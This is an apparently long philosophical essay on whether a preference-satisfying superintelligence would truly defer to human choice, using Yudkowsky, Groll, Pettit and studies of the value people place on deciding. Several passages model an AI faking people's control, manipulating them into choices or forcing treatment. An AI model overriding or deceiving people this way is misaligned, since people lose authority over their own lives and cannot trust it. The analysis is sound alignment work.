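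Being heard may please people less when the listener is a superintelligence, even if it listens honestly. In *Procedural justice in authority relations*, Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007) found in two experiments that having a voice affected people's views of a procedure less when their outcomes depended heavily on the authority's decisions. They suggest that people who depend this much on an authority assume it may not consider their views. People would depend on a superintelligence more than they have ever depended on a manager, and they would have no way to check whether it considered their views.

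None of this would stop a system that never got caught. People get angry at a sham only if they suspect one, and a superintelligence might hide its interventions far better than a magician hides a card. If people wanted only to feel in control, a perfect deception would satisfy them completely.

### Steering and feeling that you steer

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether you would plug into a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

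Some people may refuse the experience machine only because they prefer the life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they had been living in one all along and could unplug and return to reality. About half chose to stay. When he told them that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, most chose to stay. So not everyone insists on living in reality whatever it is like, but many people give it some weight, and a preference need not be universal or absolute to count.

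A system that satisfies preferences would treat a show of control differently from one that maximises good feelings. In one future the saver picks her funds, and in another she only believes she does. Choosing might feel the same to her in both, and she is richer in the second, so a system that maximised good feelings would deceive her. On Russell's definition, her preferences are over complete futures, so if she prefers the future in which her choice takes effect, the other leaves that preference unmet, even if she never finds out.

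The difference doesn't guarantee that the second kind of system will be honest with her. Suppose that choosing is worth $1,500 a year to her, of which $900 is for feeling in charge and $600 is for being in charge. If she chooses, she gets $4,000 from her funds and $1,500 from choosing, or $5,500 in total. If the system fakes her choice, she gets $5,000 from its funds and $900 from the feeling, or $5,900. The deception satisfies her preferences better, even though the system has counted the $600 in full. If she would also give up more than $400 a year not to be deceived, the fake becomes the worse option. Many people probably would, but the system can't learn this by watching people who don't know they are being deceived, because they behave just like people who really are in charge. It would have to ask people, or learn from how others react when they discover a sham.

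Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on how to build a superintelligence that benefits people, writes in *Free to Optimize* (2009) that people may have preferences about the world as well as about their own minds. His example is "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do". In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether Yudkowsky meant that two people in identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said yes, if one of them was in love with a real person and the other with a puppet that had no feelings. Ord answered that this was a theory of the good life and that "fun" was a strange name for it. Ord seems right about the name, but a system that satisfies preferences can count the difference between the two people's lives whatever it is called.

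### A gift of $250

*Free to Optimize* describes two ways strong help can harm people. People who are sure that help will come may stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. Help can also be so thorough that a person's choices no longer affect what happens to her. Human helpers rarely manage this because they can't foresee enough, but a superintelligence might.

In an example from Yudkowsky, an AI wants you to end up with at least $1,000,000. It studies you and foresees that, left alone, you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250 and goes away, and you earn the rest. It seems obvious that you made nearly all of the money yourself, but your work made no difference to how much you ended up with. If you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the whole million.

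Now suppose the AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 and leaves you to earn what you can. It has given you 4,000 times as much, but Yudkowsky thinks it has interfered with your life less. The table shows what you would end up with in each case.

| What you earn | With an AI that tops you up to $1,000,000 | With an AI that gives a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
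| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

In the last column, each dollar you earn leaves you a dollar better off, while in the middle column your earnings make no difference to what you end up with until they pass a million. So you can't tell much from the size of a gift about how much control it takes away. That depends on how much the result would have changed if you had chosen differently, taking into account how the system would have responded. If the result would have been the same whatever you chose, the choice was not yours in this sense.

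One can object that the gift was already in your hand when you started work, so if you had stopped then, you would have had only $250. Yudkowsky's answer refers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An open box holds $1,000, and a very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take the closed box alone. Some people take both boxes, since the money is already there or not. Others take only the closed box, because people who do so almost always find it full. People who reason in the second way should also think that the AI would have given you more than $250 if you had been going to stop working, while those who reason in the first way may feel that the $250 left you in full control. The two groups disagree about the table's middle column, so they also disagree about the test's result whenever a system acts on a prediction. This disagreement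 doesn't arise if the system waits and tops up your money at the end of the year, when everyone can see that your work changed nothing.

A more worrying objection is that the test seems to make you care about the AI's private reasoning. Suppose the AI gives you the flat million because it has calculated that you will then have exactly $1,999,750, the amount it has chosen for you. Its action and the result are the same as before, yet Yudkowsky's essay implies that it has now taken control. He accepts this and replies, "My utility function is not up for grabs". People may want what they want, including help from something that doesn't plan their lives in detail.

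A reader's comment under the essay explains the test in terms of how the AI would have acted if you had worked more or less hard. The AI that wanted you to have exactly $1,999,750 would have given you $1,499,750 if it had foreseen earnings of $500,000, whereas the flat gift would have stayed the same. So the two systems have different policies, and people often care about policies. For example, an employee whose boss has approved all her decisions may still object if she learns that he would have reversed any he disliked. Another reader added that the difference in results should be in proportion to the difference in what you do. Without that condition, a system could pass the test by making a good choice of funds pay a dollar more than a bad one.

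A third reader thought the example proved too little, because even with the top-up, your choice decides whether you earn a fortune by working or receive it as a gift while idle. This is true, and it matters for a system that counts complete futures. Someone who loves her work and doesn't care about money loses nothing to the top-up. But someone who works to get richer doesn't know that her work has no effect on how rich she ends up. The test has to apply to whatever result the person is trying to bring about.

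People also don't always want their results to depend on their choices. They buy insurance to weaken that connection, and most would probably like their income never to fall below some minimum. The saver might happily ask the system to cover her worst losses. If it did, it would be following her choice about how much her other choices should matter.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case that counts against the test. A man decides to do something for his own reasons. Unknown to him, somebody else stands ready to make him decide that way if he wavers, but never has to step in. Frankfurt argued that the man is fully responsible for what he does, though he couldn't have done otherwise. The saver may likewise pick exactly the funds that the system would have forced on her. She still chose the list herself, so her wish for authorship is satisfied. But if she wants her choice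 to be final, it matters that the system would have overridden any other list, and she has only token deference.

The result has to depend on the choice a person makes, even if that choice reflects her tastes poorly. It isn't enough for the result to vary with what she wants, as it does when a system buys funds to match a saver's tastes.

### Can a machine decide for you at all?

The test catches the Criss-Cross, since the spectator gets the same card wherever she cuts. It doesn't catch the riffled deck, because she would have got a different card if she had picked one, but the magician made sure that she didn't. A superintelligence might control people in this way without blocking any of their choices, by arranging what they see and hear until they choose what it prefers.

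*Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, an online essay, argues that in one sense nobody can make your decisions for you, however capable they are. A superintelligence may predict what you will do better than you can. But a prediction or simulation of your decision is accurate only because you would decide that way, so you are still the reason for the decision. Suppose the system shows the saver a proof that she will buy the share fund. She can buy bonds instead, in which case the proof was wrong. If she buys shares just because of the proof, she has chosen to defer to proofs. The essay adds that a system can't help by telling you what you have decided, because until you decide there is no decision to report.

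Readers replied that a system doesn't need to show anyone a proof, because it can start from the decision it wants you to make and find the words that will lead you to it. One compared this to a cook boiling a kettle, who clearly boils the water even though she doesn't direct how heat moves through it. Another said that when someone else controls the context and the method never fails, the immediate cause of your action is still in you but the ultimate cause isn't.

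The essay answers that strong manipulation doesn't produce your decision at all, because whatever is left after it is no longer you. This protects the claim, but if "your decision" means one that nobody has manipulated, then a manipulator can't make it by definition, and people will want to know how to tell when they have been manipulated. The essay acknowledges that this needs a theory of which outside influences leave a person intact. One reader's example shows how hard the line is to draw. A superintelligence that wanted to help you find a spouse might make the right person's self-driving car bump into yours when you were both looking for someone new. The reader saw this as a skilful version of seating two friends together at dinner.

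Even if the claim is right, it protects less than people want, because it allows a person's decisions to be her own and still have no effect. The spectator cut the deck freely, but the magician still gave her the card he had chosen. A saver could likewise make every decision about her funds while the system fixed what she earned from them.

The test therefore needs a further condition to cover the riffled deck. The result must vary with the person's choice, and the system must not determine that choice by arranging what leads up to it. The condition can't forbid all influence, because any adviser influences the people they advise. A reasonable version might let a system tell the saver which funds it thinks are better, and why, but not let it select true facts because they would make her agree. Keeping to this limit would be difficult for a system that can foresee how she will respond to every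 sentence it might say.

### Rules in place of favours

Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence should not help people one at a time. His essay opens by defending the legal doctrine that courts should follow precedent, because people can plan their lives only if they can predict how judges will rule. Similarly, people know how gravity works and that it has no exceptions, so they learn to use it instead of praying for their aeroplanes to stay up.

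Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could improve the rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone. The rules would be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. He notes that modern law does poorly by this standard, because no one person can know all the regulations. He presents such rules as a minimum that any other arrangement should match, not as the best one. For the saver, the rules might be that no fund can hide its fees and that everyone gets a basic pension. She could still invest badly, and she would get the result of her own choice.

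A reader doubted that such rules could be simple. Gravity is easy to state, but a rule that nobody dies by accident requires something that can recognise an accident, and people might end up controlled by an alien mind in the form of a law of nature. The reply was that people need to be able to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. Judges' reasoning is very complicated too, but people can often predict it because they reason in the same way.

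A superintelligence might also foresee how everyone's life would go under each possible set of rules. If it picked the rules to bring about particular lives, it would resemble the AI that gives you a flat million because it wants you to have exactly $1,999,750. Simple rules offer some protection, because a rule short enough for people to remember, applied in the same way to everyone, can't be adjusted to give each of eight billion people a particular result. The system could still favour some kinds of life over others, as legislators do.

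Fixed rules also have an obvious drawback. A patient could choose the treatment with a 60% chance of survival when a word or a small exception from the system would have led her to the one with a 90% chance. Even people who like stable rules may want an exception when they are the patient. One reader, who imagined living in such a world, asked whether people could sometimes leave it for somewhere easier, since a game that is too painful can drive people to despair. If the system let people leave when they wanted to, it would be following their choice about how much of the game to play, but if it decided when someone had suffered enough, it would be granting favours again.

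## How much weight would a superintelligence have to give the preference?

A superintelligence that aimed to satisfy a person's preferences would leave a decision to her, whether by a fixed rule or case by case, only if that satisfied her preferences better than making the decision itself. How often it did so would depend on how much she values deciding for herself and how much better its decisions would be than hers.

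Suppose a person faces a single decision that affects only her. If she decided, she would get a result worth w to her, and if the system decided, she would get one worth s. Deciding for herself is worth a further c. She ends up with w + c if she decides and with s if the system does, so the system overrides her when s is greater than w + c.

In the Zurich delegation game, the average principal valued the right to decide at 16.7% of what she would get by keeping it. If c is a share p of her own result in this way, the system overrides her when

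s > (1 + p) × w.

With p at 16.7%, the system lets a person make a choice worth 100 unless it can offer an outcome worth more than 116.7. The saver, whose own funds would earn $4,000, keeps choosing for herself unless the system can earn her more than about $4,670.

A system that knew people well would use each person's own premium for choosing, and these premiums vary a great deal. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) used 1,422 people's choices between lotteries to find two lotteries that each person liked equally. They then measured how much each person would pay to pick one of the two instead of having someone else pick. Since each person liked both equally, choosing could not get them a better result. The average premium was 5.0% of the lotteries' expected value, but 53.8% of people would pay to choose (14% on average), while 27.1% would pay someone else to choose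 (9% on average).

Under this rule, the system should decide for a person with a premium of −9% even if its result would be worth only 92 to her and the result of her own decision would be worth 100.

The average premium also fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss rather than a person. If a superintelligence seems to people more like a coin than a stranger, they may value keeping a decision from it even less. But the Japanese participants paid twice as much to keep a project from a program as from a person, which suggests the opposite.

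### Fixed and proportional premiums

Suppose someone values making her own choice at $1,500, however much is at stake, and the system would improve any result by 5%. The improvement is worth more than $1,500 once the stakes pass $30,000, so she keeps only the decisions below that amount. If the system could improve every result by 20%, the limit would drop to $7,500. A fixed premium on choosing therefore protects only small decisions, and fewer of them as the system becomes more capable.

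With a proportional premium, the size of the decision makes no difference, because the improvement and the premium grow together. Someone with a premium of 16.7% keeps a decision if the system would do no more than 16.7% better, and loses it otherwise, whether $300 or $30 million is at stake.

This gives an odd result in small matters. If the system can pick a sandwich she would like 20% more than her own choice, it picks her lunch, even though the difference is worth only a dollar or two. Most people would probably find this more annoying than having a machine handle their pensions. Adding a flat premium of even a few dollars to the percentage would let her choose her own lunch and would not noticeably change the $30 million.

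The evidence suggests that the premium rises with the stakes. In Zurich it roughly doubled when the payoffs doubled. Meemann asked 107 people how much they would pay for the right to pick between two lotteries they had rated as equally good. The 95 who offered anything at least once offered an average of 7.72 points when the stakes were high and 4.62 when they were low. In nearly half of all cases, however, people offered nothing, and most paid for some decisions but not for others, so a single percentage only roughly describes even one person's preference.

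Nobody has measured the premium with real stakes large enough to change someone's life. DeCaro and colleagues describe a study by Tyler (2006) in which retirees chose between two hypothetical investment plans. 62% chose average returns with the chance to discuss their needs with an adviser over above-average returns without those discussions. The choice concerned the money they live on, but "above average" had no number attached, and being heard gives people less control than deciding, so we can't use the study to estimate p for a pension.

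### Ten decisions

Suppose a woman faces ten decisions, each with a result worth 100 points to her if she makes it herself. The system would do better on all of them, adding 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 40, 80, 150, 400 and 1,000 points. If she puts a premium of 16.7 points on making each decision herself, she keeps the four where the system would add 15 points or less. Those four account for 32 of the 1,722 points the system could add, or less than 2%.

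Other estimates of the premium change the picture less than one might expect.

| Her premium | Decisions she keeps | Points at issue in them (of 1,722) |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, the average in Freundt and colleagues | 2 | 7 |
| 14%, the average among those who would pay to choose | 3 | 17 |
| 16.7%, the average in Zurich | 4 | 32 |
| 32%, the top of Korting's range | 5 | 52 |
| Just over 40%, the algorithm experiment after allowing for overconfidence | 6 | 92 |

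With a premium of 5%, she only just keeps the decision where the system would add 5. The highest premium in the table is more than eight times the lowest, yet it leaves her with only about 5% of the points. To keep half of them, she would have to value deciding ten times as much as the result, enough to keep the decision where the system would add 1,000.

The answer depends on the gains, which are invented. If the system could never add more than 15 points, she would keep all ten decisions. Many areas of life may be like this, such as what to have for dinner or which friend to call, where people already choose about as well as anyone could for them. The 32 points look small because a few of the gains are enormous. A superintelligence would probably find some enormous gains, but it's much less clear how many decisions they would involve.

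Four decisions out of ten sounds like more than token deference. They could include important ones, because a proportional premium applies to decisions of any size. If the system would find her a house that suited her 10% better, she would still choose her own. If she chose her home, her work and her city nearly as well as the system would have, she could reasonably feel that she was running her own life.

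But she keeps those decisions only because the system expects her to make them well. The 100 is its forecast of the result she will get. Suppose it could find her a house worth 110 and foresees that she is about to buy one worth 50. Her premium is now about 8 points and the gain from overriding her is 60, so the system steps in. Her choice stands only if its result is at least 86% as good as the system's. A premium of 16.7% therefore gives her a margin of error, but it never makes her choice final, as real deference would. If the stakes are high, that margin is wider than token deference requires.

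### Advice in place of override

The system could tell her what it would do and why, and then let her decide. If she usually took the advice, her result would be nearly as good as the system's, and overriding her would gain little.

In the decision where the system would add 1,000 points, she would get 100 without advice and the system would get 1,100. If she has a 90% chance of following the system's advice, her expected result is 1,000. Adding 16.7% for the value of deciding gives 1,167, which is more than 1,100. The system would therefore satisfy her preferences better by advising her and leaving the decision to her, even though it is the one with the most at stake. This holds as long as she would follow the advice at least about 84% of the time.

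This seems to me the best reason to think that a modest premium could leave people with a good deal of authority, but it depends on the system not knowing which occasions will be the exceptions. A system that can foresee her reaction knows each time whether she will take the advice. It lets her decide when she will and overrides her when she won't, because her result is then worth 100 again. The better its predictions, the closer she comes to being allowed to decide only when she agrees with it.

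### When control becomes scarce

If a superintelligence had already taken over most of a person's decisions, she might care much more about the few that remained. The premiums measured so far are for one decision at a time, so they would be too low for those remaining decisions.

Suppose her premium on each decision is 167 points divided by the number of decisions she still holds. With ten decisions, the premium is 16.7, as before. When the system takes over the decision where it would add 1,000 points, her premium on each of the other nine rises to 18.6. It then takes the decisions where it would add 400, 150, 80 and 40. She has five left, and her premium on each is now 33.4. The system could add 20 points to the next one, which is more than the original premium but less than the current one. She therefore keeps all five, which account for 52 of the 1,722 points the system could have added.

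The order matters if the system looks at each decision only once. If it began with the decision where it would add 20 points, it would take that decision, because the premium at that stage would be only 16.7. Once it had also taken the five larger ones, giving this decision back would lose 20 points but be worth 33.4 to her.

Accounting for scarcity lets her keep one more decision, which is another close call. The system preserves the value of control by leaving her some decisions, and it will leave those where its help would add the least. Under this formula, control over even her last remaining decision is worth only 167 points to her, so she could never keep the ones where the system would add 400 or 1,000.

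The system could also make her decisions less scarce without giving up anything that matters. Suppose it added ninety trivial decisions, such as the colour of her front door, on which it could do no better than she would. She would then have a hundred decisions, each worth only 1.67 points to her. The system would take all ten original decisions, including the one where it would add just 2 points, and leave her the ninety trivial ones.

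Most people wouldn't accept ninety choices of paint as a replacement, so the formula must be wrong about what becomes scarce. A person probably cares about having some say over the important parts of her life, such as her work, her family and her health. Suppose the three decisions with the largest gains concern these, and that she would give up 500 points to avoid losing all three. The system leaves her the one where it would add the least, 150 points. She now has five decisions, worth 182 points, about a tenth of the total. That is a real improvement, but it depends on a preference that no experiment has tried to measure.

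### If money mattered less

A superintelligence might make everyone rich. An extra dollar usually matters less to people the more they have, so the extra wealth they would give up by deciding for themselves could matter less to them.

Suppose that each 1% rise in income is worth the same to the saver at any income, which is a common assumption in economics, and that choosing her own funds is worth as much to her as a 2% rise. She would give up about $1,000 a year to choose if she earned $50,000, and about $100,000 if she earned $5 million. A system that could earn her another $5,000 a year by choosing for her would override her at the lower income and leave her alone at the higher one, even though she cares equally about choosing at both.

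This works only if the system's advantage doesn't grow with her wealth. If it earns her 10% more at every income, its advantage is always worth more than her 2%. Getting richer would return the decision to her only if she eventually hardly cared about being 10% richer. Perhaps most people would reach that point at $5 million a year, but billionaires hire fund managers, which suggests that some of them still care about such gains.

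Money also can't make up for everything. Abundance wouldn't narrow the gap between a 60% and a 90% chance of surviving an illness, and it might make that gap more important, since a longer life is worth more when life is good. If the decisions where the system would add 20, 40 and 80 points were all about money, and abundance made those gains worthless, the woman would keep seven decisions out of ten, accounting for 172 points. The system would still make the other three, which account for 1,550.

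### Rights that people won't sell

A preference can also be too strong to measure with any premium. In *Do people care about democracy?*, Güth and Weck-Hannemann (1997) let people sell their right to vote in the German federal election of October 1994, using a procedure that gave them no reason to misstate their price. According to DeCaro and colleagues, most voters treated the right as invaluable.

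Tontrup and Morton (2015) found in *The Value of the Right to Vote* that people value the right to vote apart from any use they make of it. They offered people money for their votes during a real election. Significantly more people refused to sell than later voted, so some turned down money for a right they then didn't use. People were also more willing to take money for staying home on election day than for giving up the right.

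In *Why Votes Have a Value*, participants paid a significant premium for the right to vote as shareholders, although their own vote hardly affected what they earned. The premium disappeared when the vote had no material consequences for them. The paper concludes that people enjoy belonging to a group that exercises power. If so, a superintelligence couldn't satisfy them with elections that decided nothing, at least if they knew it, but might satisfy them with elections in which each person had one vote among millions.

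A refusal to sell is hard to interpret, because it shows only that the highest price offered was too low, and experimenters have limited budgets. And some people don't refuse. *Are votes still for sale?*, a post from INVEST, a research centre at the University of Turku in Finland, describes an American study in which 25% of voters would sell their vote for at least $418. The study used a list experiment, which asks people how many statements on a list apply to them but not which ones, so that they can admit to something embarrassing.

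Some people may also object to selling their vote but not to losing it. A man who would turn down $10,000 for his vote might miss the election without hesitation to take his daughter to hospital. That suggests he values some things more than his vote, even though he won't sell it. Someone who thought no gain could outweigh his vote would have to avoid even the smallest risk of losing it. He couldn't go on holiday the week before an election in case his flight home was late, and few people are that careful about any right.

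Even so, refusals could matter more than everything else in the ten-decision example. Suppose the woman keeps her four close calls and also refuses to trade away the decision where the system would add 1,000, which might be a medical one. The five decisions she keeps account for 1,032 of the 1,722 points. One such refusal outweighs any premium researchers have measured, so the result depends heavily on which decisions people refuse to trade. The evidence covers votes, where one person can change almost nothing, and I wouldn't assume that people feel the same way about their cancer treatment. Some patients do refuse treatment that would save them, and others ask the doctor to choose.

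A superintelligence that wasn't sure how strongly she felt would have to allow for the chance that she felt strongly. Suppose it thought there was a 90% chance that her premium was 16.7% and a 10% chance that it was 2,000%. The average would be about 215%, high enough for her to keep eight of the ten decisions. It could find out her actual premium by asking her, but there would be a 90% chance that she would then lose four of those eight.

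### Paying to keep a decision and being paid to give it up

People often ask for much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Economists call this the *endowment effect*. If it applies to decisions, studies of what people would pay to choose will find smaller premiums than studies of what they would accept to stop choosing.

The estimates fit this pattern. In the Zurich game, the principal started with the right to decide and stated the terms on which she would give it up, and the average premium was 16.7%. Freundt and colleagues measured what people would pay to choose and found 5.0%. But the Zurich game also involved effort and affected another person's earnings, so the difference could have several causes.

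Some of the endowment effect may come from confusion. Cason and Plott gave people a card that they could exchange for $2 and asked them to name a selling price. The experimenters then drew a price at random and bought the card if that price was high enough. The best answer was $2, but 83% of people missed it by more than 5 cents. Cason and Plott think people ask for too much because they don't understand how such procedures work. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* takes the opposite view. The dispute also affects the Zurich results, because the experimenters there used a similar procedure to measure what each gamble was worth to people. Since they used it for both gambles, some of the errors should cancel out.

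If the gap is real, a system that goes by people's preferences could find that they support whichever arrangement is already in place. Suppose the saver would want at least $2,000 a year to give up choosing her funds, but would pay at most $600 a year to get the choice back after losing it. If the system could earn her another $1,000 a year by choosing for her, she would keep the decision if she has it now, but wouldn't pay what it would cost to take it back if the system has it.

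Both figures could be right even if her ranking of complete futures doesn't depend on where she starts. A future in which she loses a decision she once had is different from one in which she never had it, and she may well mind the first more. In that case the system should hesitate to take decisions from people who are used to making them. It would have less reason to hesitate with their grandchildren, who might grow up with a system that had always picked their funds. They would only have to decide whether starting to choose was worth $1,000 a year, and many would probably say no.

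### How large the gains could be

In the premium experiments, a delegate could at most double what a participant expected to get. A superintelligence might offer much more. Large gains may outweigh the preference for deciding for oneself, as an extra $8 did for nearly all the students who chose between imaginary jobs.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025) that the possible gains are vast. He suggests that people who imagine utopia tend to picture a society like ours without its worst flaws, and that the gap between that utopia and the best future we could achieve might be far larger than the gap between today and that utopia. He roughly estimates that, if humanity survives this century, we should expect a future less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one. If a person valued futures on the same scale, and a system could raise hers from a tenth as good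 as the best to the best itself, she would keep control only if deciding for herself were worth at least nine times as much to her as the future she would make.

However, MacAskill is writing about how good futures are, which may differ from how strongly people prefer them. Someone might be so content in the ordinary utopia that the best feasible future would be only 5% better by her own ranking. Her premium of 16.7% would then outweigh the gain, and the system would leave her in the ordinary utopia she had chosen. So the gains depend partly on whose preferences the system serves, and people who are easily satisfied have less to lose by deciding for themselves.

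It also matters whether the system goes by the preferences people have or by those they would have if they understood the alternatives. A person who can't imagine the best feasible future may put no value on reaching it, but she might value it greatly once she had seen it. MacAskill leaves aside whether a great future must also come about through a good process. He says we should act as though we had almost no idea what the best futures look like, and he would like the world to reach a state in which society can guide itself towards them. Our ignorance is a strong reason for humans to keep their options open, but it would be a weaker reason for people to keep making the decisions if a superintelligence knew what the best futures look like.

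### When other people are affected

Few decisions affect only the person who makes them. If overriding her would be worth a total of h to other people, the system overrides her when s + h is greater than w + c. Her premium counts once, however many other people are affected.

Suppose a doctor decides which of her 500 patients to see first. The decision is worth 100 points to her, and she would give up 16.7 points to keep it. If the system could do better by only a tenth of a point per patient, the patients would gain 50 points in total, and the system would take over the list. Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, use a similar example of an AI that allocates resources in a health service, perhaps more fairly and efficiently than people could, while senior doctors lose some of their discretion.

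They point out that losing the freedom to behave badly is often progress, as it was when societies stopped letting people keep slaves or send children to work in factories. They worry that we might end up living in "a well-curated moral zoo", run by machines so good at restricting our choices that we never notice the limits. A system that satisfies preferences would restrict us on slightly different grounds. It would consider how much a choice harmed other people and how much they minded, but not whether the choice was wicked. It would let you be as selfish as you liked in private, but it might stop you from playing the trumpet if the noise bothered your neighbors enough.

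Large numbers can also favor letting people decide, because thousands of people may want to make the same kind of decision. Suppose 10,000 people in a town each value driving their own cars at 10 points a year, or 100,000 in total, and each death counts as a loss of 50,000 points. The system would let them drive if taking over would prevent one death a year, but not if it would prevent three. It might also find a way to let them drive and keep everyone safe, for example with cars that brake before they hit anybody. A capable system would have many such options, so effects on others would justify an override less often than they do for a government with only bans and fines.

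People may also have preferences about someone else's life even when it doesn't affect them. Suppose a woman's religious community has 10,000 members, and each has a faint wish, worth a hundredth of a point, that she marry within it. Together their wishes count for 100 points. Marrying the man she loves, who is outside the community, is worth 50 points more to her than the alternative, and choosing him herself is worth another 20. Her total is only 70, so the system arranges for her to marry within the community, even though she cares far more than any one of them does.

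One could tell the system to ignore preferences about how other people live. That would protect her, but it would be an extra rule that isn't part of the goal of satisfying human preferences as fully as possible. It would also exclude preferences most people would like to count, such as a mother's wish that her grown-up son should run his own life. Wishes of that kind could outweigh the community's. If a population strongly wanted everyone to be free to choose, that would protect each person far more than the extra value she places on deciding for herself could. She would have less protection in a population of people who wanted to run each other's lives.

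### Adding up different people's preferences

When a decision affects only one person, the system doesn't need to compare the strength of her preferences with anyone else's. If we multiply all the numbers that describe her choices between gambles by ten, they describe those choices equally well, and the override rule gives the same answer because her premium and the system's gain both grow tenfold. The scale matters when the decision affects other people too. The system then has to compare her 16.7 points with her neighbour's 50, and their choices don't show whether a point represents the same strength of preference for both.

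A superintelligence could measure the preference by how much people would pay to satisfy it. Suppose a woman would pay $200 a year to decide for herself when to run the saw in her workshop, and her neighbour would pay $300 a year to have the system schedule it. By that measure, the system should schedule it. But if he earns ten times as much as she does, and a dollar therefore matters a tenth as much to him, his $300 matters only as much as $30 of hers, and she should keep the decision. A system that counted every dollar equally would give rich people more control over their own lives and other people's.

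Another method is to give everyone a scale of the same length, from the worst future they can imagine to the best. This seems fair because each person has the same total influence. But control would take up most of the scale for someone who cares about little besides running her own life, and less of it for someone who also cares deeply about her children, her faith and her garden. The second person might want to decide for herself just as much as the first and still be overruled more often.

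How a superintelligence weighs the preference for choosing could have large effects. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz found that this preference was widespread in nine countries but that its strength differed starkly between them. Within countries, it was stronger among people who valued self-reliance more. If the system took such differences at face value, people in some countries would keep more decisions than people in others, which is what they would want for decisions that affected only themselves. But when a decision affected others too, people who cared more about control would get their way more often, and their neighbours would be worse off.

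People would also have a reason to exaggerate how much they want to decide for themselves. If a strong wish to decide helped them win disputes with their neighbours, they would benefit from seeming stubborn, and parents might even raise their children to be stubborn. A superintelligence could probably tell when an adult was pretending, but it couldn't treat the children's wishes as pretence, because those wishes would be sincere by the time the children grew up.

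## Is weighing a preference the same as deferring to it?

A superintelligence that weighs a person's wish to decide still determines who decides, however much weight it gives that wish. The woman with ten decisions kept four of them because the system calculated that leaving those four with her was slightly better. If it had found a way to gain another twenty points on each, it would have taken them too. So one can object that she never had authority over any of the ten, only a wish that was strong enough to prevail in four cases.

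On this view, a larger premium changes how often people get their way, but it never makes a decision theirs.

### Two patients who refuse an operation

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, explains the difference with two hospital patients. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands that the operation has small risks and large benefits, but he refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl needs the same operation and refuses it just as firmly. But Carl is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, so a surrogate has to decide for him.

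Suppose neither man has the operation. Carl's surrogate has concluded that forcing it on him would do him more harm than good. Bob's doctor made no such judgment, because Bob's refusal settled the matter. Each man's will explains why he did not have the operation, but in different ways. Groll calls Carl's will *substantially decisive*, meaning it is one consideration among others about what is good for him and in this case outweighs the rest. Bob's will is *structurally decisive*. It works like an order, which is meant to make the person who receives it stop comparing the pros and cons.

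The difference between weighing and deferring becomes clear when the stakes rise. If the tube would give Carl twenty more years instead of two, his surrogate might rightly change her mind. Bob's doctor could cite a similar gain to try to persuade him, but it would give her no more right to operate.

Groll then imagines a doctor who treats Bob the way the surrogate treats Carl. The doctor considers Bob's wish, finds that it outweighs everything else, and tells him, "I have decided that you should not have surgery". Bob gets what he wants because he wants it. He is still upset, because the decision wasn't hers to make.

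A preference-satisfying superintelligence behaves like this doctor. Under the override rule, a large enough improvement always outweighs the person's wish to decide. Her will is therefore substantially decisive at best, even if the superintelligence never overrides her.

Van Oosterum calls Groll's approach the "exclusionary strategy" and counts at least three philosophers who have defended it. The strategy builds on Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, a reason to disregard certain other reasons. According to Sheintul's *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022), Groll holds that overruling competent adults for their own good always violates their right to decide. This right isn't a preference, because Bob would have it even if he hardly cared who decided.

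Groll doesn't think it is always wrong to treat a competent person's will as one consideration among others. He compares two company owners. Zella bans trans fats from the canteen because her employees have asked her to and she agrees that it would be good for them. Eleanor bans them for her employees' good, although all of them oppose it. Groll objects to Eleanor because, unlike Zella, she acts on the belief that her employees aren't judging soundly. A superintelligence would resemble Zella as long as it agreed with people. Whenever it overrode somebody, it would resemble Eleanor, except that its low opinion of that person's judgment would usually be correct. Groll admits that he hasn't explained why it is wrong to step in when someone really is about to choose badly, and calls this a hard question.

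### The patient who is afraid

Wright makes a similar complaint about Russell's machines. A patient knows that a treatment would be best for her overall, but she refuses it because she is afraid of the pain. Wright argues that a machine built to satisfy her preferences might conclude that she really wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into having it. If she had strong preferences against manipulation, it would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. A machine that respected her will would accept the refusal first and only then help her with the fear.

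Russell's machine can give more weight to the patient's choice than Wright allows. A complete future includes pain and fear, so her refusal may show that she prefers a shorter life without the treatment to a longer one with it. The machine should then leave her alone. If she wants the choice to be her own, choosing is also part of what she wants, whereas Wright says the machine would value her choosing the treatment only as a means to her overall good.

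Wright's point still holds in this case, where the patient ranks the future with the treatment higher and is giving in to fear. Both machines would probably try to calm her first, but they differ if she still says no. Suppose the treatment is worth 200 points to her after subtracting the pain. If being forced would lower her total by 150 points, Russell's machine forces her. If it would lower her total by 250, the machine accepts her refusal, but for the reason Bob's doctor gave.

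### A kind ruler

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom leads to a similar objection. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if he never does. A servant whose master never gives an order still does as she likes only because he lets her, and he could change his mind at any time.

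Pettit thinks some interference is compatible with freedom. Laws can be, if something forces the government to follow the interests and opinions of the people it governs and those people can effectively contest what it does. Critics who apply this theory to AI conclude that even a perfectly well-meaning superintelligence would be a master, since nobody could stop it if it decided to interfere.

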